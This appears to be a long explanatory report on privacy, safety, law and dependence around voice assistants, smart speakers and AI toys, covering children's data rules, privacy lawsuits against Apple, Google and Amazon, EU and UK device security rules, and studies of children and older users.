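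The ban on training is narrower than the FTC's announcement suggests. Once Amazon has deleted a child's data, it can't use that data to build or improve anything new, but it can keep using whatever it had already built, as it can with adults' recordings. The 18-month rule also doesn't protect a child who talks to Alexa every week from age four to twelve.

Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its approach with the FTC before launching Alexa for children, and that its Kids service requires verifiable parental consent and shows children no interest-based ads. The case settled, so no court tested the allegations. But Amazon confirmed the central allegation when it said it keeps recordings until parents delete them, partly to give parents "insight" into how their children use Alexa.

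### What the American privacy rule now requires

The FTC amended its rule under COPPA in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule already counted a recording of a child's voice as personal information. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) adds biometric identifiers that software can use to recognise someone, such as voiceprints.

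Industry groups wanted the rule to cover only identifiers that a company uses to recognize people. The FTC refused, partly because that would let companies collect voiceprints and save them for later use. But it dropped a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data" after critics objected that some of this data couldn't identify anyone.

| What the company does with a child's voice | Does a parent have to consent first? |
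|---|---|
| Answers one request, then deletes the sound immediately | No, but the company must publish a notice |
| Saves the recording | Yes |
| Makes a voiceprint, even briefly | Yes |
| Gives recordings to another company to train AI | Yes, separately |

The exception in the top row comes from a 2017 policy in which the FTC treated a child's spoken request as a replacement for typed words. The exception applies only if the company collects nothing else about the child and uses the recording for nothing else. Some companies asked for a similar exception for voiceprints that they delete promptly. The FTC refused because thieves could steal the data even if it were stored only briefly.

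The COPPA rule requires separate consent for AI training when a company passes data to someone else, according to Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)*, a law firm's summary. A company that trains its own speech model on the recordings therefore seems to need only the general consent. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes COPPA Rule*, the rule also now bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. This ban should rule out a default like Amazon's for children's profiles.

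But the rule leaves out many of the children a speaker hears. It covers only services aimed at children and general services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's data. An ordinary Echo in the kitchen may record a visiting six-year-old for years without Amazon knowing that a child is speaking. If the family has a children's speaker, the visiting child's parents have probably never agreed to the recording, much like the adult guests who never saw the terms.

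The rule is also mostly about data, so a toy could comply with it and still give a child harmful advice. One organisation asked the FTC to address the ways chatbots keep children engaged, but the FTC decided not to regulate specific techniques for now.

### Do children think Alexa is alive?

Many young children place a voice assistant somewhere between a person and an object. In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, interviewed 28 children aged three to six who had talked to one. Some gave it properties of both a living thing and a machine, and others said it was neither. These answers make some sense, since an assistant does talk back.

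In a 2023 study by psychologists at Duke University, 127 children aged four to eleven watched short clips of Alexa and a Roomba and answered questions about each. They were more likely to say that Alexa could think or get upset than that the Roomba could, so speech seems to influence these beliefs more than movement does. Few thought that either machine could feel a tickle or a pinch. The children generally considered it wrong to yell at or hit either machine, though the older ones objected slightly less.

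In a 2017 MIT study, 26 children aged three to ten played with Alexa, Google Home and two other talking machines, and most found them friendly and trustworthy. Psychologists at the University of Louisville later found that by age seven or eight, children tended to take factual questions to a voice assistant and personal ones to a human, which is sensible if the assistant's answers are accurate.

Voice assistants can give children dangerous answers. In December 2021 a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Alexa had taken the idea from a web article warning people not to do it. The girl's mother was in the room, and Amazon later said it had fixed the error. A child who has found Alexa reliable on subjects like dinosaurs may not recognize that an answer like this is unsafe.

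All of these experiments were brief and took place before LLM-based assistants reached homes. A child may think differently of Alexa after three years of asking it for songs than after twenty minutes in a laboratory. The children also did not use an assistant that remembers their favourite colour, an ability that would presumably make it seem more alive.

### Learning, reading and help for disabled children

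The best evidence of a benefit to children comes from story time. When an adult reads to a child and stops to ask questions about the plot, the child understands more of the story. In a 2022 experiment, the Irvine team randomly divided 117 children aged three to six into four groups. Each group heard the story from either a person or a voice assistant, with or without questions along the way. The assistant's questions helped about as much as a person's. Children who were asked questions talked more about the story, drifted off topic less and looked at the book more.

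In an earlier experiment by the same team, 90 children of the same ages understood a story about equally well whether a smart speaker or a person asked them questions about it. They spoke more and used a wider range of words when they answered a person, but they were easier to understand when they answered the speaker, perhaps because they were trying to speak clearly. For bedtime reading, a speaker is therefore slightly worse than a parent who is free to read, but it could be a real help to a child whose parent is on a night shift.

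Both experiments measured what happened during or just after a session, so they can't show whether children read better a year later. The researchers also wrote the assistant's questions themselves. In 2021, Amazon added a feature that takes turns reading aloud with children, but nobody seems to have published an independent trial of it.

Studies of disabled children have run longer, but they are very small. In 2018 a team led by Yale researchers placed a social robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged six to twelve for a month. Each child played games with the robot and a caregiver for half an hour a day. Afterwards the children were better at sharing attention with an adult, even when the robot was not there. The study had no comparison group, so the daily half hour with a caregiver may explain some of the improvement.

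Some people practise their speech on the Echo because it responds only if it understands them, according to reviews by disabled people and their families. But speech software works worst for the people who most need the practice, and it improves by learning from recordings of people who speak as they do. During the FTC's consultation, some companies argued that strict rules on voice data could hold back speech apps for children and disabled people. They were right that the software needs recordings, but parents can agree to share them for that purpose, and by default Amazon did not ask them.

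### Does giving orders to Alexa make children rude?

Parents worried early on that children who gave Alexa curt orders would speak to people the same way. In 2018 Amazon and Google added settings that reward children for saying "please". Little evidence supports the fear, but one experiment shows that a speech habit can carry over from talking with a device to talking with people.

Researchers at the University of Washington had 22 children aged five to ten talk to a cartoon character on a tablet. Now and then the character slowed down, and the children learned to say "bungo" to speed it up. Then each child talked to a parent, who also deliberately slowed down. Fifteen of the 22 said "bungo" to the parent. Only four said it when a researcher they barely knew slowed down.

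The children had evidently transferred the habit, but with some social judgment, and many seemed to treat it as a private joke with their parents. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that Alexa makes children rude, and is better evidence that they know whom they can tease. It also tested a new, funny word, so it can't show how years of giving commands affect whether children say "please".

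Studies in homes are rarer. Another University of Washington team put an Echo Dot in ten families' homes for four weeks and recorded how they used it. When Alexa misunderstood someone, relatives often helped by rephrasing the request or coaching a child to say it more clearly.

### How many under-13s use AI

The most recent American figures come from *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published on 27 October by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is the research arm of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families. Its nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged nine to 17 found that 36% of nine-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, rising to 55% at eleven and 73% at thirteen. Among children aged nine to twelve, 26% used one at least weekly. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

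The figures for a single age are rough. If the sample had about 135 children at each age, the margin of error on the figure for nine-year-olds would be

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 135) ≈ 0.08

or eight percentage points either way. The rise with age is much too large to be a fluke of sampling.

Children weren't especially keen on the chatbots they used. Only 15% of users aged nine to twelve enjoyed them "a lot", and 4% of all the young people surveyed chose ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. The institute suggests they may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine.

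An earlier survey by Common Sense Media (2026) found much higher use, at 86% of 1,204 children aged nine to 17. The October figure of 65% counts only use in free time, so homework probably explains much of the gap. More than four in ten children in the earlier survey said that no parent had ever talked to them about AI safety. SSRS, the firm that ran the survey, recruited the children through parents on its survey panel (*The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). These parents may be more attentive than average, in which case the true share of children who have never had that talk could be higher.

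*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that children also turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. In the earlier survey, heavier users were lonelier and less happy. The report, quoted in Local News Matters' *Kids increasingly turn to AI before adults for help* (2026), suggests that unhappy children may seek out AI, or that relying on it may crowd out better ways of coping. A survey done at a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

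Neither survey covers children under nine, the age group in most of the experiments, and neither measures smart speakers separately. A nine-year-old who asks an Echo for a joke every morning may not think of that as using a chatbot.

### Toys that hold conversations

In 2017 Germany banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected talking doll, because strangers could listen through it, and told parents to destroy it. Cayla had a limited stock of answers, but a toy that uses a language model can discuss almost anything the model learned from the internet.

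The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, first included AI toys in 2025. It found that Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy, would talk about sex at length and explain where to find knives and matches. FoloToy suspended sales. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys in November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, which shows that a maker can fix the problem.

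Two other toys failed badly. The GoLabs AI Panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first. Both toys' filters became less effective as the conversation went on. This weakness is common in language models because a long conversation can outweigh the developer's initial safety instructions. It matters more in a toy because a bored child may keep talking for an hour.

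PIRG's researchers are adults who set out to find failures, so their tests don't measure how often a four-year-old would hear such things. *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that NBC News also coaxed a plush cat made by Contixo into describing wartime atrocities. But a child could ask a toy where the knives are without trying to make it fail.

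The privacy failures happened without any provocation. Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's Kamomo robot pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The robot pet also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that its maker says prevents this. If a toy sends a company everything it hears in the room, the company can hardly claim the exception for a child's specific request.

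On 23 November more than 155 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They had found over 50 such toys on Amazon's American site, many advertised for three-year-olds even though the listing's age setting was 16 to 18. Some could copy a relative's voice.

Amazon responded within ten days. It removed toys from makers including Miko, Curio, Alilo, GoLabs and Ropet, according to the campaign group Fairplay (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Amazon says brands now need advance approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements, but it hasn't explained how it will judge them. Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few toys and that eBay had not done the same.

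KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a California law will soon ban the sale of these toys for four years. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor also signed laws in September to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

A ban would also stop the sale of better toys, which some children might learn from. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that the problem goes beyond bad answers, because a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy" and a chatbot reverses the balance by supplying the story. The reading experiments suggest that this depends on the design. Their assistant asked a few prepared questions about a book and left the child to answer, so it couldn't bring up knives, and the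 child still did most of the thinking. A toymaker could build such a limited toy today, but it would be harder to sell as a friend.

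## What have courts and regulators done?

Apple and Google have agreed to pay a combined $163 million to settle American lawsuits over voice assistants that activated by mistake, but both had changed their rules on human review of recordings years earlier. Amazon could owe far more under an Illinois law that sets damages for each voiceprint a company makes without proper consent. European law sets tighter limits on what companies may collect, though regulators have seldom enforced it against voice assistants. The EU's main security rules for connected devices won't apply until December 2027.

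### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Both lawsuits began in the summer of 2019, after the news stories about contractors listening to recordings. Apple's settlement covers people in the United States who owned or bought a Siri device, such as an iPhone or a HomePod, and whose private conversations Apple obtained when Siri was activated unintentionally between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Judge Jeffrey White approved the $95 million deal in September 2025 (*Lopez v. Apple, Inc.*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Apple did not admit wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

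Claimants in Apple's $95 million Siri settlement could ask for up to $20 per device, for at most five devices. They received about $8.02 per device, according to iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*. The payout seems to have been lower because claimants listed several devices each. About two-thirds of the fund was left for them after legal costs, enough to cover nearly eight million devices at $8.02 each. Only about 2.19 million of 85.2 million eligible people filed a claim, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026), so the average claimant must have listed three or four devices. The iDrop News article suggests that more people applied than expected, but the 2.6% claim rate was below the 3% to 5% that court documents had predicted.

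KQED's *Apple to Pay $95 Million to Settle Lawsuit Accusing Siri of Eavesdropping* compared the settlement with Apple's $705 billion in profits since September 2014. At that rate, Apple earns $95 million in about twelve hours. The settlement also required Apple to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019 and to publish a page explaining what people agree to when they join "Improve Siri" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), but neither term affects how often Siri wakes by mistake.

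Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a privacy lawsuit over Google Assistant. Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved the settlement on 13 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, probably depending on how many they bought. People whose conversations Google Assistant recorded by mistake can expect about $2 to $10. The lawyers get $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs. Google denies wrongdoing, and nobody gets paid until the court enters a final judgment.

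The people Google recorded get the least because they had the weaker case. In 2022 Judge Freeman let buyers sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition, but she refused to certify a class of people who were recorded when the assistant activated by mistake. So someone who bought a speaker may receive several times as much as a guest whose conversation it recorded.

In February 2025, Freeman refused to stop more than 69,000 people from leaving the Google class to pursue individual arbitration, according to Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation*. Mass arbitration can put more pressure on a company than a class action because the company usually has to pay a fee for each case. In the Apple case, White rejected opt-out requests that two law firms had submitted for long lists of people. He found that the requests didn't reliably show that those people wanted to leave,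 and ordered a notice to correct the misleading information they had received.

*Garner v. Amazon* continues in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, where three non-registrants can still pursue their own claims over false wakes. The registrants want their dismissed class claim reinstated, and the latest filing listed by Law360 is Amazon's opposition of 15 May.

### Why Illinois voiceprints could cost Amazon more

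The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or broke the law on purpose, or for their actual losses if those are greater.

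In November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. According to his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Amazon acknowledged that about 1.18 million Alexa users with an Illinois billing address had enrolled in voice ID by June 2023. Lawyers on the Duane Morris podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) thought the class might be the largest any American court had certified that year.

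Amazon's set-up screen asked people to authorise "the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID". The plaintiffs say that no prompt used the word "voiceprint" or "biometric", so nobody gave the informed consent that the law requires. Amazon argues that voice ID doesn't create a voiceprint in the legal sense. It also argues that customers understood what they were agreeing to, because 87% of people in a survey it commissioned concluded from the wording that Amazon did collect a biometric voiceprint. These arguments are awkward together, but defendants may make both. Valderrama left them for a later stage of the case.

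The judge excluded Michael Gunderson, one of the three people who had offered to represent the class. Gunderson had enrolled in 2022, three years after the lawsuit began, so Amazon could argue that he knew what he was accepting. For similar reasons, Lorlie Tesoriero lost her claim over any recordings made after she sued in *Garner*.

The fixed sums matter because few people could put a dollar figure on the harm from having a voiceprint collected. Amazon's registrants lost in *Garner* partly because they couldn't link any loss to Amazon's statements. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that people can sue over a violation of the law without showing any further injury. At $1,000 each, 1.18 million people could claim about $1.2 billion, and at $5,000 about $5.9 billion. Apple's settlement comes to a little over $1 for each eligible person.

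Fixed damages help plaintiffs less when each person's case is different. Federal wiretap law, which the Google plaintiffs also relied on, allows a court to award $10,000 without proof of loss, but the court would have to examine what each smart speaker recorded and whether the people in the room had consented. By contrast, everyone who enrolled in Amazon's voice ID went through the same screens, so one ruling on Amazon's wording could decide the matter for all of them.

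Illinois has since reduced the amounts at stake. In 2023 its Supreme Court ruled that a company could owe damages for every scan, in a case over employees' fingerprints. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, said the case could cost it $17 billion. Legislators responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied that limit to cases already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The Alexa plaintiffs had been counting at least two violations per person. The appeals court also emphasised that the sums are maximums, so a judge could award much less.

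*Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that the Seventh Circuit refused in March to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. Mediation had failed in February, and the two sides were due to try again on 29 October.

The Illinois law has already changed some products, mostly by keeping them or some of their features out of the state. Sony doesn't sell Aibo, its robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois, and Google doesn't offer face recognition on its Nest cameras there. In 2021 Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over face recognition, and later that year it shut the feature down worldwide. But the law still lets a company make as many voiceprints as it likes if it asks properly. Amazon could probably comply for its own customers by adding a sentence to the set-up screen. Getting consent from guests would be harder, because a smart speaker may analyse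 their voices too and they don't see that screen.

### Voice data under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. A company needs a legal ground for each thing it does with personal data, including recordings it can connect to a person. A voiceprint used to recognise someone gets extra protection, and companies generally need the person's explicit consent to make one.

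The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published guidelines on voice assistants in 2021. Under these guidelines, a company doesn't need consent to carry out someone's request, but it generally does for other uses of the recording, such as improving its software. The board did not accept a false wake, when an assistant starts recording by mistake, as valid consent. A company that discovers such a recording should delete the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. The board also objected to assistants that keep data until the user asks for deletion, because the law allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it.

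A European court that followed the board's guidelines would probably find Amazon's American default unlawful, but the guidelines aren't binding. No European regulator seems to have imposed a large fine over voice recordings. The clearest success came from the threat of enforcement. In August 2019 Hamburg's regulator opened an urgent procedure against Google over the leaked recordings, and Google agreed to stop human review throughout the EU for at least three months. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into Siri recordings in October 2025.

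Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let people get the data that their connected products generate, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. It also covers voice assistants when they interact with such a product. The owner of a robot vacuum could ask for its cleaning logs, and probably its map, and send them to a repair firm or a rival app. The owner couldn't use the act to send them to Amazon, Apple or Google, because the EU excludes the largest platforms from receiving data this way.

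This right belongs to the product's user, in practice the person who owns or rents it. A cleaner whose working hours appear in the vacuum's log has no claim under the Data Act, though she may have one under the GDPR. The owner can get personal data about her only if the GDPR allows it.

### What the rules would have required of DJI

Sammy Azdoufal's login worked on nearly 7,000 strangers' robot vacuums because DJI's servers never checked whether the robots were his. European data protection law would treat this as a security failure even if nobody misused the pictures. Once a company knows that a stranger has opened its customers' cameras, it has 72 hours to report the breach to a regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the owners.

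If a company in DJI's position can't be sure who else got in, it has only a weak argument that the risk was low because the people it knows about were harmless researchers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only when the risk is high, which would make the company's own judgement of who got in matter more.

The Data Act would have done less. Azdoufal wanted to steer his own robot, and the act would have entitled him to its data but not to control of its motors. The act also doesn't prevent developers from forgetting to check permissions. If anything, it gives them more places to forget, because servers have to supply data to more apps and repair firms.

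The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing the fault. From 11 December 2027, anyone selling a connected product in the EU must protect it against unauthorised access, collect only the data it needs and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The missing check was on a server, and the act also covers servers that the product depends on, if the maker designed them or had them designed.

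But most makers of ordinary robot vacuums will be able to assess their own products. The act sets stricter checks for a list of more important products, including general-purpose voice assistants for the home, security cameras and talking toys. An outside body has to assess these unless the maker fully follows an approved standard. Vacuums aren't on the list, even though many carry a camera that an owner can steer into a bedroom.

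Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. These reporting duties also cover products that were already on sale on that date.

If DJI had discovered its fault this autumn, it might still not have had to report it as an exploited flaw, because the act requires reliable evidence of a malicious attacker and exempts good-faith research. DJI said it had found no misuse. A separate duty to report severe security incidents may cover a case like this, but that is open to dispute. The Ecovacs intrusions would have been much clearer, because a stranger who shouts abuse through a family's vacuum is plainly malicious. Ecovacs would have had a day to send its warning once it had reliable evidence of how he got in.

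Britain's rules for connected products have applied since April 2024 and are much shorter. A maker can't use the same default password on every device, must publish a way to report security problems, and must state how long it will provide updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. In a case like DJI's, Azdoufal would have had somewhere to report the fault and a right to an acknowledgement, but the rules would not have required DJI to check permissions on its servers or to repair the fault by a set date.

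| Rules | In force in February 2026? | Do they require the missing check? | Who must the maker tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Yes | Yes, as part of a general duty of security | A regulator, unless risk is unlikely; owners if risk is high |
| EU Data Act | Yes | Not specifically | Nobody |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes, from December 2027 | Authorities and affected users, if attackers have exploited the flaw |
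| UK product security rules | Yes | No | Nobody |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Yes, for makers that apply for the label | Nobody |

### America's missing security label

In March 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary programme meant to help shoppers recognise safer products. A maker whose product passed a test could print a shield on the box, with a code linking to details such as how long the product would receive updates. The criteria covered a product's app and cloud service as well as the device, so a thorough tester would have had reason to check whether one customer's login worked on another customer's robot.

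The FCC chose UL Solutions, the company that had given the Romo its highest rating, to run the programme. In June 2025 the FCC began investigating UL Solutions' ties to China, and the company withdrew that December, before any product had carried the label. The programme may yet revive, because an executive order from June 2025 kept a plan to require the label on consumer devices that federal agencies buy from January 2027. DJI would probably not have qualified for the label, because the FCC excludes companies that it lists as security threats.

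The FCC's newer ban applies only to foreign-made robots, so an American company that made the same mistake as DJI could still sell its vacuum.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main national regulator for privacy cases is the FTC, which can act against companies that mislead customers or treat them unfairly, usually after the harm has occurred. In 2023 it accused Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete the algorithms it had derived from videos that staff had reviewed unlawfully. By contrast, the FTC's settlement over children's Alexa recordings, announced the same day, let Amazon keep what it had already built.

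Regulators' cases can also help private lawsuits. After the FTC settlement, the judge in *Garner* ordered Amazon to hand over possibly millions of documents, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow.

### Notices, limits or local processing?

American law on home devices has mostly relied on notice and choice, in which a company explains what it does and the customer decides whether to accept. The industry defends this approach by arguing that people want different things. Some would happily let Alexa remember every conversation for better answers, and a strict rule would take that option away. Recordings also help software understand people with unusual accents or speech impairments. Companies can point out that hardly anyone used Amazon's setting for keeping recordings at home, and that owners in the 2019 survey by Malkin and colleagues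 accepted the use of most of their recordings to improve the assistant.

Critics reply that very few people make the choice the law relies on. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. In a home, the person who accepts the terms also chooses for everyone else. Most owners in the 2019 survey wanted recordings to expire, but few had ever deleted one. When most people keep the default setting, the company that picks it largely decides for them.

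Fixed limits on data collection would take the decision about what to collect away from both the company and the customer. Maryland has gone further toward such limits than most American states. Since April 2026, its privacy law has allowed companies to collect only the personal data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the customer requested. They may collect sensitive data, which includes biometric data, only when strictly necessary, and they may not sell it even if the customer agrees.

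Much depends on what counts as "necessary". Setting timers doesn't require last year's recordings. Amazon could argue that Alexa+ does, because customers are paying for an assistant that remembers. A company that described its service broadly enough could keep almost anything. A limit in days is harder to get around, and customers who wanted a longer memory could still ask for one. But it would treat all recordings alike, and a company might have a good reason to keep the transcript of a disputed purchase longer than others.

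Local processing avoids much of this argument, because a company can't misuse or leak what it never receives. The industry says its best features need large models, and tests of HomeLLaMA, the Hong Kong researchers' local assistant, support that for vague requests. But some Echo speakers that can turn on a lamp without an internet connection still upload the recording afterwards. No law clearly forbids this. European law does require companies to design products with data protection in mind, taking account of cost and current technology, so a regulator could ask why the upload is necessary.

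Keeping data at home doesn't protect the people who live there from one another. A controlling partner could read a history stored on a kitchen speaker at least as easily as one stored by Amazon. Limiting how long either history is kept would help.

Companies and privacy advocates also disagree about who should enforce the rules. Companies complain that fixed damages mostly reward lawyers and can threaten a firm's survival over a technical mistake, and Illinois legislators partly agreed. Privacy advocates answer that regulators have too few staff to pursue more than a handful of cases. Maryland sided with the companies and lets only its attorney general enforce its privacy law, so a resident whose speaker collects too much can complain to the state but can't sue under the act.

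## Do people come to depend on these products?

Many people build small habits around a voice assistant, and for some blind, disabled and older users it does tasks that another person would otherwise have to do. Households also depend on the companies behind the devices, because a talking robot or a robot vacuum can lose most of its abilities when its maker shuts down a server. The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. Older people often report feeling less lonely with a talking device, but most of the studies were small or had no comparison group, and researchers rarely checked how people felt after giving the device back.

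The differences between these kinds of dependence become clear if the device stops working. Someone who relies on it for practical tasks has to find another way, or another person, to do them. Reliance on the company means that the maker can cause that loss by changing its terms, ending a service or going bankrupt, whatever the owner wants. Someone who relies on the device emotionally misses it because they turned to it for comfort or companionship. Many people would be annoyed at having to set an alarm by hand but would not feel lonelier without the speaker.

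### Habits, and help for people who need it

Older people can keep up a routine with a voice assistant for months. In *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions*, Shade, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave Echo Dots to 50 Americans who lived alone with chronic pain and were 79 years old on average. The researchers encouraged them to start an Alexa routine of meditation, music, games and jokes every morning and evening for 12 weeks. Out of a possible 168 times, people whose version used their name and favourite music started it about 127 times on average, compared with about 101 for people with a generic version. Because the researchers had asked them to do this, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have formed the habit unprompted, or would miss it.

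The gains are larger for people who can't easily use a screen or their hands. A blind person can set a timer without a screen-reading app, and someone who can't get out of bed unaided can turn off the light without calling a carer. In 2018 Alisha Pradhan and two colleagues analysed 346 Amazon reviews that mentioned disabled people using an Echo, and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments who used one regularly. They found that people with many kinds of disability used the Echo, and that it took some work off carers. Because only some buyers write reviews, the reviews can't show how many disabled buyers gave up on the device. The help it provides could still add up. If a disabled person makes eight requests a day and would otherwise have had to ask somebody for a quarter of them, the speaker replaces two requests for help a day, or about 700 a year.

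People gain less from a voice assistant when it misunderstands their speech. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) follows one adult with Down syndrome who used Alexa at home for nine months. Alexa had trouble understanding the person's speech, required particular words and could not keep track of a conversation over several turns. The author attributes many of the breakdowns to the assistant rather than to the person's abilities, and expects language models to fix some of them.

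Deaf and hard of hearing people may not be able to speak to Alexa. For *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), researchers built a tablet that speaks commands aloud for them. The user forms a command by tapping words suggested by a language model. Alexa didn't respond to its wake word in the synthetic voice, so the researchers had to play a recording of a human saying "Alexa" first.

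Older people don't always find speaking easier than typing. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 269 people aged 60 or over who had chronic pain and at least three other conditions. One group got a health programme called ElderTree on a Google smart display, another got it on a touchscreen laptop, and a third got neither device. After eight months the groups did not differ in quality of life or in how much pain interfered with their lives. The laptop group used ElderTree more often than the display group and liked it better. The display, chosen in 2020, had problems with Wi-Fi and voice recognition, so a current model might do better.

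Replacing a human helper can also reduce social contact, because asking for help is a reason to talk to someone. The best evidence is about ChatGPT rather than speakers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

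Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some of them wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Two weeks after the experiment, the loneliness gap was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. People who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more, while minutes of use per day made no difference.

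The effect is small, and participants knew which group they were in. The sample also left out the people who rely on AI most for practical tasks, because everyone had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. A blind man who uses a speaker to run his home might well refuse. The speaker makes him more independent, but he may have fewer conversations, and nobody has measured how these effects compare for the people most affected.

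### When the maker ends the service

Smart speakers send almost every request to the company's servers, so their owners depend on the company to keep those servers running. Alexa runs on Amazon's cloud service, and a fault there on 20 October 2025 left many Echo owners without a working assistant for hours. The outage was more serious for people who use a speaker to control their lights because they can't walk to the switch than it was for most owners.

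When a robot's maker closes, its owners can lose the robot permanently. Moxie was a $799 tabletop robot for children aged about five to ten, made by the Californian start-up Embodied, and it used language models in the cloud to hold conversations. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and that the robots would soon stop working. Most buyers could not expect a refund. The company wrote a letter to help parents explain the loss, and some parents posted videos of their children crying.

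The videos show that some children had become attached to the robot, as one would expect of children who credit talking machines with feelings. They can't show how common this was, because parents are unlikely to post videos of children who weren't upset. Nobody seems to have published a study of how long the distress lasted. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. This allowed families with the technical skill to set it up to keep using the robot, but was little use to others.

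A solvent company can end a service too. The German company Vorwerk closed its robot vacuum brand, Neato, in 2023 and promised to keep its cloud service running for at least five years. In October 2025 it told customers that it was shutting the service down because security standards and regulations had changed too much for it to run the old systems safely. The robots still clean when someone presses the button. Owners lose the app, including its schedules and the lines that keep the robot out of certain rooms. This is an inconvenience for most people, but someone who can't bend down to press the button can no longer use the robot.

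The trial of ElderTree ran into the same problem when Google ended Conversational Actions in June 2023. ElderTree depended on this feature, which let outside developers offer spoken programs on Google's devices. Landucci and colleagues had to stop recruiting four months early and cut the programme short for eight people with smart displays, even though Google was thriving and the devices still worked. The people in the trial had no contract with Google covering the feature and probably didn't know it existed.

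A routine can therefore fail because of any of several companies. Suppose a spoken command to turn on a lamp needs the speaker's maker, the maker of the smart plug and the developer of the skill that connects them. If each has a 5% chance in any year of withdrawing its part, the chance that all three parts last three years is

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

so more than a third of such routines would break. The 5% is an assumption, but buyers have little to replace it with. In 2024 FTC staff checked the web pages of 184 connected products and found that about 89% did not state how long the maker would provide software updates.

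Companies can also remove a feature from a product that otherwise keeps working. In 2025, Amazon ended an option that let Echo owners keep their recordings at home. People who disliked the change could unplug the speaker, but that is harder for those who have come to depend on it.

### Speakers and robots for lonely older people

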